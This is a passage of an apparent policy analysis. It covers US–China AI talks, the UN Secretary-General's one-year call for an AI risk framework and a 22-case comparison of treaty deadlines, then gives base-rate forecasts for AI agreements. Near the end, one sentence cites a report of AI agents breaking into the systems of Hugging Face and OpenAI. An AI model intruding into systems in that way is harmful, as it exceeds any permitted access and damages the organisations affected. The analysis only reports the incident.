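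Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's 24 September visit to Washington, about two months later than he had suggested in May. The meeting seems to have happened more because of Xi's visit than because of Bessent's estimate. Missing the estimate had no consequences for either side, but both governments would have found it awkward if Xi had come to the White House and they had nothing to announce on a subject they had promised to discuss.

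The White House published the results late the following night. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the United States and China would create a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what Trump now calls super intelligence, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next meeting of the dialogue would take place "by November". The White House did not explain what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

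On 2 October, eight days after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work. This does not strictly contradict the September agreement, since two governments can warn each other about accidents without testing models together or adopting the same rules. But it suggests that the Americans meant the dialogue only for exchanging concerns. If so, a meeting held on time would not show that the two sides were nearer to an agreement.

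"By November" was ambiguous, since it could mean before 1 November or before the end of the month. It required only a meeting, at any level and on any agenda, and neither government had attached a consequence to missing it. It is not publicly clear whether the dialogue met. Both governments' accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November concentrate on what Trump and Xi said to each other. A generous reader could count that meeting because the two presidents did discuss AI, but leaders talking for part of an afternoon is different from officials working through a list of risks.

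### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that, in the Chinese account of the meeting, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for their overall relationship.

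Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, but his descriptions of the agreement differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first referring to "any military decisions" and later saying that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign, which few generals would want to leave to a computer anyway.

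Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. American delegates in Geneva were meanwhile resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, so Washington more likely had the narrower version in mind. The agreement would still be worth having because it would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But an oral agreement that each side can describe as it likes would be hard to enforce, and officials have no deadline for writing it down.

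The next occasion for a wider agreement is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year. Their officials also have to deal there with the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that such competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right about a promise that requires little of either side, but this is less likely to be true of joint testing or incident reports, which would require each government to show the other something about its most capable systems.

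### The Bridgetown call

António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held their summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. About 150 people were due to attend, some online. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome and had left military uses of AI off the agenda, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The one-year date was therefore Guterres's own, and the summit did not adopt it for governments.

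He described the task in more than one way. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quoted him calling on member states to "develop within the next year" a framework "backed by independent and credible oversight". But he also told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carried the UN's own news report. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, he asked for work "toward" a framework, and he gave no date in Xinhua's report of the speech.

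Governments could begin discussions at almost any UN meeting in 2027. A draft still under negotiation might satisfy a loose reading of "develop", but states would first have to choose a forum, agree on who would write the draft and decide whether one government could block it. They have done none of this. The goal could become less ambitious as the date approaches, as happened with Guterres's 2026 date for an autonomous weapons treaty.

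The contents are more definite than the date. Guterres listed the following:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not carry these out alone

His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said three days earlier that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own AI safety systems. By that description, no country would have to ratify it, and it would count as finished on the scale when governments adopted the text.

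Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary and includes no other governments, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by their own boards, while Guterres wants governments to agree on common standards.

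### How governments have replied

Speakers at the summit supported Guterres's aims, but none of those quoted by allAfrica addressed his one-year limit. Mottley argued that only governments willing to legislate could limit the power of AI companies. She wanted a "kill switch", as a condition of sale, that would let a small state cut off access to a model in an emergency. She said participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most capable models under human control.

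Many governments had already backed parts of the framework. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a call for mandatory testing before companies release their models, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. The first signatories came from 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Türkiye, and were joined by the president of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states had signed. The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible, but set no date for it.

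France led a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which pledged at a meeting on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed the resulting Paris Call. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron proposed that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they could sell in a market.

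Unlike Guterres's date, Macron's proposal would give companies a reason to care whether a framework exists. It would work only if enough large markets adopted the condition together. It could also provoke Washington, as the proposed charge on shipping emissions did in 2025.

The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the UN also expected Chinese experts. AFP, in The Express Tribune, called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries were racing each other. That is a reasonable judgement about binding rules, given what Trump had said in Shenzhen four days before, but it fits Gill's voluntary framework less well. At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China were among 86 countries that signed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments to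 regulate, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), and critics found it too generic to protect the public.

Independent oversight is the hard part, because giving outside evaluators a right to examine American and Chinese models would require both governments to give up some control over technology that they regard as a strategic asset. Washington and Beijing might sign a list of testing principles, and companies could then carry on as before. Governments could meet the date by leaving oversight out, but the agreement would be weak on the one point that Guterres himself attached to the date.

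### Who would carry the framework after Guterres

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, about five weeks after he set the date. UN members had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown, and he could only say that he would advise them to make control of AI a priority. A new Secretary-General can repeat the date, change it or drop it without breaking any commitment. They will also have to deal with wars, budgets and staff appointments in the first months of 2027, when governments would need to choose a forum and start drafting.

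Two UN bodies could take over the work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all governments, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The organisers did not intend the two-day meeting to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence for governments but do not negotiate. Guterres told the Security Council that states should use both bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking risks.

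In 2027 the panel plans to publish a fuller report, and the dialogue is due to hold its second meeting in New York. It is hard to write a technical text at an annual meeting that lasts a day or two and has well over a hundred delegations, so governments would need to appoint a smaller drafting group beforehand. They could instead use the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Geneva is due to host the next one in 2027, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). The United States and China both signed the last summit's declaration, but the host sets the agenda, and Switzerland has not adopted Guterres's date.

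## What separated the dates that were met from those that were missed

Most governments at the November 2026 conference seem to have wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they missed the 2026 date. Other negotiations with deadlines, including two recent ones on pandemics and plastics, give some idea of what theirs lacked.

### The pandemic and plastics talks

The WHO's members missed their May 2024 deadline for a pandemic agreement. They adopted one on 20 May 2025, a day after a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. They reached agreement by moving the hardest subject, the sharing of pathogens and vaccines, into an annex. They then missed the annex's May 2026 deadline, which is now May 2027. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex,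 according to WHO (2026).

The main dispute is over contracts. Developing countries want anyone who receives a pathogen or its genetic data to sign a binding promise to share the benefits, and richer countries are reluctant. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) make this point in *WHA79*, written for Third World Network, which shares the developing countries' view. They also report that Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish in 2026, while many other governments warned against rushing. In November, African countries asked to discuss a model that keeps samples and data in the country or region they came from (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

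In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution, and governments began negotiating late that year, aiming to finish by the end of 2024, according to UNDP's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. They planned for their session in Busan, South Korea, to be the last. It failed because a few oil-producing countries held out against more than 100 others that wanted to restrict plastic production, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

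Plastics treaty delegates tried again in Geneva in August 2025. With two days left, the chairman, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, closed the working groups and issued his own draft, then a revision just before 1 a.m. on the final day. The talks ended with four rival texts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Jaap Ramaker had also replaced a disputed draft with his own in the test-ban talks, but delegations there had already agreed on most of what to ban. The plastics delegates had not, and any state can hold up the treaty because they have never agreed on whether they may vote.

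About 100 countries still want the plastics treaty to address plastic production, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on it. A new chairman, Julio Cordano, has written a guide for negotiators that includes optional wording to leave production out, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, more than two years after the target date.

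### Twenty-two dates

The table below covers these two dates and 20 others. Its columns work as follows:

- **Who could block.** "None alone" means that a vote could override a single state. This includes the test ban and the pandemic agreement, because an assembly could vote on them even though the delegations that wrote them worked by consensus.
- **Cost of missing.** This is high if a missed date would soon have brought a penalty or taken away something the negotiating states valued. It is low if they could go on talking. Embarrassment doesn't count, since most missed dates cause some.
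- **Draft a year before.** "Disputed" means that a complete text existed but had many brackets, or that delegations had not accepted it as a basis for talks.
- **Core settled.** This is "yes" if the states whose consent the agreement needed had settled its central bargain before the last round of talks.
- **Result.** The steps are 1 (met, with the hard parts), 2 (met by a thin agreement), 3 (late by under a year), 4 (late by a year or more) and 5 (never, so far).

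| Agreement and date | Kind of date | Who could block | Cost of missing | Draft a year before | Core settled | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay Round, December 1990 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | No | No | 4 | Farm trade, until 1993 |
| Uruguay Round, December 1993 | Expiry | Any state | High | Yes | Yes | 1 | Films, some services |
| Test ban, 1996 | Target | None alone | Low | Disputed | Yes | 1 | Nuclear disarmament |
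| Landmines, December 1997 | Target, forcing event | None alone | Low | Yes | Yes | 1 | Strict inspections |
| Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | No | No | 2 | Trading and forest rules |
| Kyoto's detailed rules, November 2000 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | No | No | 3 | The United States |
| Biological weapons protocol, late 2001 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | Disputed | No | 5 | Everything |
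| Doha Round, January 2005 | Target | Any state | Low | No | No | 5 | All but a few parts |
| Cluster munitions, end of 2008 | Target | None alone | Low | Yes | Partly | 1 | Some newer weapons |
| START successor, December 2009 | Expiry, target | Either side | Low | No | Partly | 3 | Missile defence |
| Copenhagen, December 2009 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | No | No | 4 | Binding targets |
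| Iran, July 2014 | Expiry, target | Either side | Low | No | No | 3 | Missiles |
| Paris, December 2015 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | No | Yes | 2 | Binding targets, most rules |
| Fishing subsidies, 2020 | Target | Any state | Low | No | No | 4 | Subsidies for building up fleets |
| New START extension, February 2021 | Expiry | Either side | High | Yes | Yes | 1 | Short-range weapons |
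| Pandemic agreement, May 2024 | Target, forcing event | None alone | Low | Disputed | No | 3 | Pathogen annex |
| Plastics treaty, end of 2024 | Target | Any state | Low | Disputed | No | 4 at best | Everything so far |
| Iran, mid-2025 | Ultimatum | Either side | High | No | No | 5 | Everything |
| Shipping emissions, autumn 2025 | Target | None alone | Low | No | No | 4 at best | Everything so far |
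| New START successor, February 2026 | Expiry | Either side | Low | No | No | 5 | Everything |
| Iran, August 2026 | Expiry, target | Either side | High | No | No | 5 | Everything |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Target, forcing event | Any state | Low | No | No | 4 at best | Binding rules |

Governments met seven of the 22 dates, and five of those seven agreements included the hard parts. They finished another four agreements less than a year late, bringing the total to 11, or half of the talks.

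| Feature | Dates met | Dates missed |
|---|---|---|
| Core settled | 5 | 0 |
| Core partly settled | 1 | 1 |
| Core not settled | 1 | 14 |
| Accepted draft a year before | 4 | 0 |
| Disputed draft | 1 | 3 |
| No draft | 2 | 12 |
| No state could block alone | 3 | 2 |
| One state could block | 4 | 13 |
| High cost of missing | 2 | 2 |
| Low cost | 5 | 13 |
| Target date | 5 | 10 |
| Expiry date | 2 | 4 |
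| Ultimatum | 0 | 1 |

Several of these codes are judgements. The landmine talks are marked "yes" for a settled core because the sponsors had agreed on a ban and did not need the United States, Russia or China. If the column counted only the largest military powers, the landmine and cluster munitions treaties would both change to "no". Governments would then have met all four dates where the core was settled and three of the 17 where it was not.

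I rated the consequences of New START's 2026 lapse as low because Russia said it would keep to the limits if the United States did, but Rose Gottemoeller would probably have rated them high. I measured lateness from the first date announced, which makes the Uruguay Round three years late. The 1993 row is an exception, included because that date worked so differently from the 1990 one. The pandemic agreement came about a week less than a year after its deadline, and it would move to step 4 if the annex counted as part of the text.

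### What went with success

A settled central bargain was the best predictor of a date being met. Governments had settled the bargain for five dates, and all five were among the seven that were met. If there were no connection, the probability of this would be less than one in a thousand. This predictor is close to circular, though, because governments that have settled the central bargain have already reached much of their agreement.

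Early agreement among key countries is a useful sign that a deadline will be met, because outsiders can often see it well ahead. France and the United States backed a complete ban on nuclear explosions in August 1995, 13 months before the test ban opened for signature. The Blair House accord on farm trade came 13 months before the 1993 deadline, and Obama and Xi announced their climate targets 13 months before Paris. The Ottawa declaration on landmines came 14 months before the signing. The New START extension was an exception. Biden and Putin agreed to it in a couple of weeks, but they were extending a treaty that both countries had already ratified.

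An early draft helped if delegations accepted it. Negotiators on biological weapons, pandemics and plastics all had a complete text a year ahead and still missed their dates. A draft with hundreds of brackets mostly records disagreements. It is also easier to tell an accepted draft from a disputed one once the result is known, which makes this column look more predictive than it is.

Voting rules mattered less than supporters of moving talks to another forum might expect. Governments met three of the five dates where no single state could block agreement, compared with four of the other 17, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Voting did not prevent the shipping framework from being delayed, because its opponents could gather a majority for postponing it.

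In consensus talks among many states, however, governments met only two of the ten target dates they set, and the resulting agreements, Kyoto and Paris, were both thin. The Uruguay Round in 1993 was the only such negotiation in which governments met the date and included most of the hard parts, and it had an expiry date that nobody in Geneva could move.

### What made little difference

Governments met a third of the target dates and a third of the expiry dates. The rate for target dates was the same whether or not they were tied to a summit or large conference (three of nine with one, two of six without). The exact match is a coincidence, but there is no sign that the kind of date matters much by itself.

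Serious consequences for failure did not guarantee an agreement. Negotiators facing such consequences met their deadlines in 1993 and 2021, when they had little left to settle. In the Iran talks of 2025 and 2026, almost every issue was still open, and fighting broke out instead. This fits Pinfari's finding that pressure works on a narrow deadlock but not on a whole conflict.

The time allowed does not consistently separate the dates that were met from those that were missed. Landmine negotiators had 14 months and met their date, while those working on the biological weapons protocol had about five years and never finished. Climate negotiators failed with two years before Copenhagen and succeeded with four before Paris, but for Paris they had also stopped trying to negotiate each country's target.

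Kyoto is the clearest exception to the pattern. Governments arrived far apart and without an accepted draft, but they met the date by leaving out the rules that determined how much their targets would require. New START is also an exception, because it was four months late even though both presidents wanted the treaty and had agreed on its outline. They had underestimated the work on inspections, and the delay did them little harm.

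### Studies of how long treaties take

In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, the economists Moser and Rose examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, many more negotiations than the table contains. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced talks and reached a deal, and found an average gap of 28 months.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival times. It estimates the rate at which talks that are still going on finish:

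h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks that have lasted t days finish, h₀(t) is the rate for a baseline case, and each x is a characteristic of the talks, such as the number of countries. A negative β means slower talks. Four characteristics mattered:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Effect on the rate of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries (logarithm) | −0.642 | Twice as many countries: about 36% lower |
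| Countries from more than one region | −0.687 | About 50% lower |
| Trade as a share of the economy (logarithm) | 0.585 | Twice the share: about 50% higher |
| Income per person (logarithm) | 0.245 | Twice the income: about 19% higher |

The researchers found no measurable effect from how much the partners already traded with each other, how large their populations were, or whether the United States or the EU took part.

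Moser and Rose were pessimistic about world trade talks, where rounds had become longer as membership grew. The 1947 round took 23 governments six months, and the Uruguay Round took 123 governments 91 months. But a round of 38 governments in 1950–51 took seven months, while one of 26 governments a decade later took 22 months. Later rounds also covered many more subjects, so longer agendas may explain some of the increase that seems to come from membership.

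The evidence is mixed on whether the subject matter of trade agreements affects how long they take to negotiate. Moser and Rose found that agreements covering both goods and services took no longer than agreements on goods alone. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* counted the commitments that went beyond WTO rules or outside their scope, and found that agreements with more of them took significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. This measure is more convincing, since an agreement can mention services without promising much about them. Talks also took longer when leaders faced political constraints at home.

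Outside technology arms control, Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) covers 168 negotiations among three or more states. Talks on security agreements took longer when an international organisation, rather than a state, made the first proposal, while talks on other subjects were shorter. The result does not show why security talks took longer. Governments may resent such organisations intruding on their defence, or the organisations may take up security problems that no government wants to lead on.

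Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, compared a random sample of agreements across several subjects. Agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that would expire or were otherwise short-term. A government that has to live with the terms indefinitely has more reason to hold out for better ones. The 2013 interim deal with Iran, which at first ran for only six months, illustrates how much easier a temporary promise can be to make. However, governments may also prefer end dates for simpler subjects, which would be quicker to negotiate anyway.

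The studies measure how long negotiations took only when governments reached an agreement. They leave out talks like the Doha Round and the biological weapons protocol, so their averages make negotiation look faster than it is, a serious limitation for anyone setting a target date. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* introduced the database behind this kind of work. It records the length of the talks, the first proposer and the number of states for 170 agreements, but none of these can show the effect of a target date.

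### Why the table cannot show cause

Governments may set a date because a deal is near or because talks are stuck. Congress set the Uruguay Round's deadline of 15 December 1993 only after the United States and Europe had settled most of their farm dispute. The round therefore had both a firm date and a mostly settled farm dispute, and the table can't show which did more to produce a deal. The later 2006 date for the Doha Round was meant to break a deadlock, so counting it as a failure would blame the date for a problem that already existed.

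People also forget failed targets, because a missed date may appear only in an old communiqué, while histories and memoirs cover conferences that end in a signed treaty. UN resolutions called for a ban on producing nuclear explosive material within five years, but states never began negotiating, so the table has no row for it. The table also omits some successes, such as the 1972 Moscow summit, which produced a thin agreement on time. Adding both cases would leave the share of dates met at about a third, but nobody knows how many other announced dates went unrecorded.

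The rows are not independent either. Three concern Iran, four come from the same climate convention and two from the same trade round. Similar governments made similar mistakes in these cases, so the 22 dates provide less information than 22 independent ones would.

A late agreement does not always mean a worse negotiation. Wolfe (2010), writing about deadlocks at the WTO, thought members' difficulty in accepting new obligations was probably a sign of how seriously they took their existing ones. A government that intends to ignore a treaty has less reason to delay signing it.

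The table also has no rows for talks without a date, and these sometimes finish quickly once the politics or the mandate changes. Sokov points to the test-ban negotiations that began in the late 1950s, in which delegations kept meeting with no prospect of progress. They agreed on a partial ban within months of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Talks on conventional forces in Europe began in 1973 and stayed deadlocked for more than a decade, until the parties negotiated a new mandate. They concluded a treaty in 1990.

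### What would come closer to a test

A better comparison would list negotiations as they began, including those with no deadline and those that governments later abandoned. People who did not know the outcomes would then code the features of each negotiation. This would keep failures from being left out and hindsight from influencing the coding, but it would not separate the effect of a deadline from the reasons for setting it.

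To measure a deadline's effect, researchers need dates that nobody chose with the talks in mind. The expiry of American trade authority in July 2007 is probably the best candidate. It set the same date for several negotiations at different stages, and the negotiators could not move it. Researchers could compare how often American and EU talks finished in the months before the expiry, since the EU had no such law. They could easily add a variable for the time left to Moser and Rose's model, provided the sample included unfinished talks.

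A rush of American deals in early 2007 would show only that the deadline effect exists. Comparing the shares of American and EU talks finished several years later would matter more. If the American talks were still ahead by then, the date would have produced agreements, but if the EU had caught up, the date would only have changed their timing. Washington knew the expiry date when it chose its partners and may have favoured quick ones, so the fairest sample would include only talks that began before Congress set the date.

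Even a clear result would apply mainly to trade deals between a few governments. For large security treaties, the closest comparison is between the test ban and the ban on producing nuclear explosive material, both of which the NPT's members asked for at a 1995 conference. Only the test ban got a target year and was finished, but it was also the only one of the two that governments were already writing.

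## Forecasts for the AI target dates

The 22 dates provide a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases that ended a given way, which is a reasonable place to start a forecast. They cannot show what a deadline causes. The last column below gives the chance of a thin agreement on the same subject by the same date.

| Question | Base rate | Forecast | Range | Thin agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
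| Will UN member states, including the United States and China, adopt a multilateral AI risk framework by 23 November 2027? | 9% | 2% | 1–5% | 11% (5–25%) |
| Will the CCW adopt a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028? | 18% | 3% | 1–8% | 33% (20–45%) |
| Will the United States and China sign a written AI agreement with specific duties by the end of 2027? | 14% | 10% | 5–20% | 45% (30–60%) |

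Each forecast starts from a base rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of similar dates that governments met out of n. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short run of failures doesn't produce a forecast of zero. The base rate is then converted to odds, which are easier to adjust (1/11 is odds of 1 to 10), and the odds are multiplied by a factor for each feature that sets the AI case apart. These factors are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

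### A UN framework by November 2027

The answer counts as "yes" only if the United States and China both accept a text adopted at the UN or at a meeting open to all UN members. The text does not have to be a treaty, but it must include independent oversight of advanced models, because Guterres included that in what he called for by his target date.

The closest matches are the nine target dates in consensus talks among many states where governments had not settled the core issues. The General Assembly can outvote any state, but a resolution that Washington opposed would not count as a yes in this forecast, so each of the two powers in effect has a veto. Governments met one of the nine dates, at Kyoto, with a thin agreement that left out the hard parts. That gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 9%, for a text with the hard parts and (1 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 18%, for any text.

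| Feature | With independent oversight | Any framework text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 10 | 2 to 9 |
| No forum or draft, and less than a year left | × 1/2 = 1 to 20 | No change |
| Voluntary, so nobody has to ratify it | × 2 = 1 to 10 | × 2 = 4 to 9 |
| Trump opposes global rules on AI | × 1/5 = 1 to 50 | × 1/3 = 4 to 27 |
| Result | 2% | 13% |

The late start reduces the chances of an agreement on oversight, since the quickest new treaty among the 22 cases, on landmines, took 11 months from challenge to final text, even with an Austrian draft after one month. It matters much less for a page of principles, and the United States and China are willing to sign general language, as both did with the Delhi declaration in February. Trump's opposition lowers the forecasts less than it otherwise would because a major power also opposed several of the earlier agreements, and the base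 rate already includes those failures. It lowers the forecast for oversight more, because oversight would let outsiders examine American models.

Subtracting the 2% from the 13% leaves an 11% chance of a thin framework. Guterres said that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune. A thin text would probably keep the safety measures and testing but only promise to study oversight requirements. It might also encourage governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses, which Guterres asked for in Bridgetown.

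### A binding CCW instrument by the end of 2028

This forecast uses the same nine cases, including the CCW's own missed date of 2026. Kyoto counts as a success this time, because a protocol that left out the hard parts would still bind its members. The starting rate is therefore 18%, or odds of 2 to 9.

The experts have two years and a set of elements that they adopted by consensus in September, which is more than most earlier negotiators had at this stage. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 to reflect this gives 1 to 3, or 25%. But Russia's delegation reportedly had no authority even to accept the word "negotiations", and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Either can block a protocol, so a factor of 1/5 seems fair, which gives 1 to 15, or 6%. A new American government could take a different view, as new governments have before, but Trump's term runs until January 2029, a few weeks after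 the target date. Halving the odds for this reason gives 1 to 30, or 3%.

Governments are much more likely to finish a voluntary text than a treaty. The odds start at the same 1 to 3, and tripling them because Russia and the United States both prefer a voluntary text makes them even. However, the consensus rule also gives treaty supporters a veto, and some might refuse a code of conduct that would reduce pressure for a treaty for years. Halving the odds for that gives 1 to 2, or 33%. If the willing states wrote a treaty outside the CCW, the answer to the CCW question would still be no.

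### A US–China agreement by the end of 2027

The end of 2027 is only the cut-off for this question, as nobody has set it as a target date for Washington and Beijing. "Specific duties" are duties that an outsider could in principle check, such as reporting a defined kind of incident within a set time.

The closest cases are the five two-sided deadlines that arrived before the parties had settled the core issues, three with Iran and two between the United States and Russia. The parties missed all five, which gives a starting probability of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, and odds of 1 to 6. Trump and Xi meet often, have already agreed on an incident channel and could sign a memorandum without Senate approval, so the odds double to 1 to 3. Trump's rejection of joint safety work halves them to 1 to 6. Neither the Washington nor the Shenzhen summit produced a single AI text signed by both leaders, which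 lowers the odds by another third to 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%.

The incident channel is the most likely subject for an agreement. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Officials could copy its form. Even people who oppose an AI treaty might accept an incident channel. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, an American free-market think tank, warned against binding commitments and recommended the Cold War hotline as a better model, though Washington and Moscow set up that hotline through a signed agreement.

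For a thin agreement, the leaders' own meetings are a better guide than the 22 dates. American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Lima in 2024 and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Only the Lima meeting led to a joint statement on AI, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes as brief and non-binding. With one success in four meetings, Laplace's rule of succession gives each future meeting a (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one-in-three, chance of producing a joint text. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami this month. If they also meet once in 2027, the chance of at least one joint text would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, assuming the meetings are independent. They would not be, since the same two men would attend both, so 45% is a safer estimate.

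### What other forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has a question titled *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. By mid-2025 its forecasters gave a 19% chance that both countries would be in such a treaty by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. Around the start of 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which required only that both countries sign one, gave 35% for 2030 and 59% for 2035. These may be the same question under a changed title, in which case some of the fall would come from people changing their minds during Trump's first months back in office. Either way, a country can sign a treaty without joining it, as both did with the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which neither has ratified.

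If the chance is the same every year, a 19% chance over four and a half years works out to about 5% for the 13 months to the end of 2027, and a 35% chance over five years to about 9%. The 10% forecast above is higher than the 5% mainly because it covers agreements that are easier to reach, such as a rule about reporting accidents, which would not control anyone's development of AI.

In October 2025, 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031, in Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021). That works out at about 2% by the end of 2028. A CCW protocol would require less of the United States, which could let others adopt it without signing, but Russia would also have to agree to it. These differences roughly cancel, so the chance of a protocol by the end of 2028 is about 3%.

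Manifold's play-money market *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed a 25% chance of a joint commitment by the end of 2027. Almost nobody had traded on it, so 25% may just be the opening price. An automated analysis on the same page put the chance at 7%. Under the market's strict conditions, the two governments would have to name a single shared test or set of technical rules, with cabinet-level backing, and recognising each other's separate standards would not count. Compared with the broader question above, 7% looks a little high and 25% far too high.

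### How AI differs from the earlier cases

A nuclear explosion remained the same thing throughout the test-ban talks, but AI models are changing quickly. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, wrote that they were doubling in capability every four months (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). At that rate, they would improve eightfold during the year that Guterres allowed and more than sixtyfold by the CCW's date. The average trade agreement that Moser and Rose studied took 28 months, or seven doublings. A treaty that set limits at a particular capability level could be out of date before governments adopted it. Rules about conduct, such as who has to approve a strike or report an accident, should stay relevant longer.

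The balance between the two leading countries is moving too. McGuire put China eight months behind and estimated that its factories would make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because it believed Chinese rivals were catching up by training their models on the outputs of American ones. In nuclear talks, the two arsenals changed slowly enough for negotiators to work from fixed numbers. In AI, a government that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to wait, and both governments may expect this at once. Only one of them can be right, but their optimism could prevent a deal that each would accept if it knew the future.

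The third difference could help, because a serious accident might push countries to agree without a scheduled deadline. As McGuire points out, the Cuban missile crisis did this for the partial test ban, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed nine months later along with the hotline agreement. But they had already been discussing a test ban for years. At the same pace, an AI crisis would have to happen by the end of March 2027 to produce an agreement that year.

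Smaller incidents have already had some effect. Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed American and Chinese officials, came out in April 2026, and Trump and Xi agreed on new AI talks in May. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face and OpenAI, after which the heads of several leading laboratories called for slower development. Only the talks and a voluntary accord among American companies followed, so it would probably take a much worse incident to produce binding duties.

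The 10% forecast allows for the possibility that a disaster makes an agreement more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster early enough to matter, and that it would raise the chance of an agreement to 30%. If the chance without a disaster is 8%, the overall chance is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 8%, or about 10%. A disaster could also make the two governments less willing to cooperate, especially if one of them had caused it or the other believed so.

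### Whether Washington should widen its lead first

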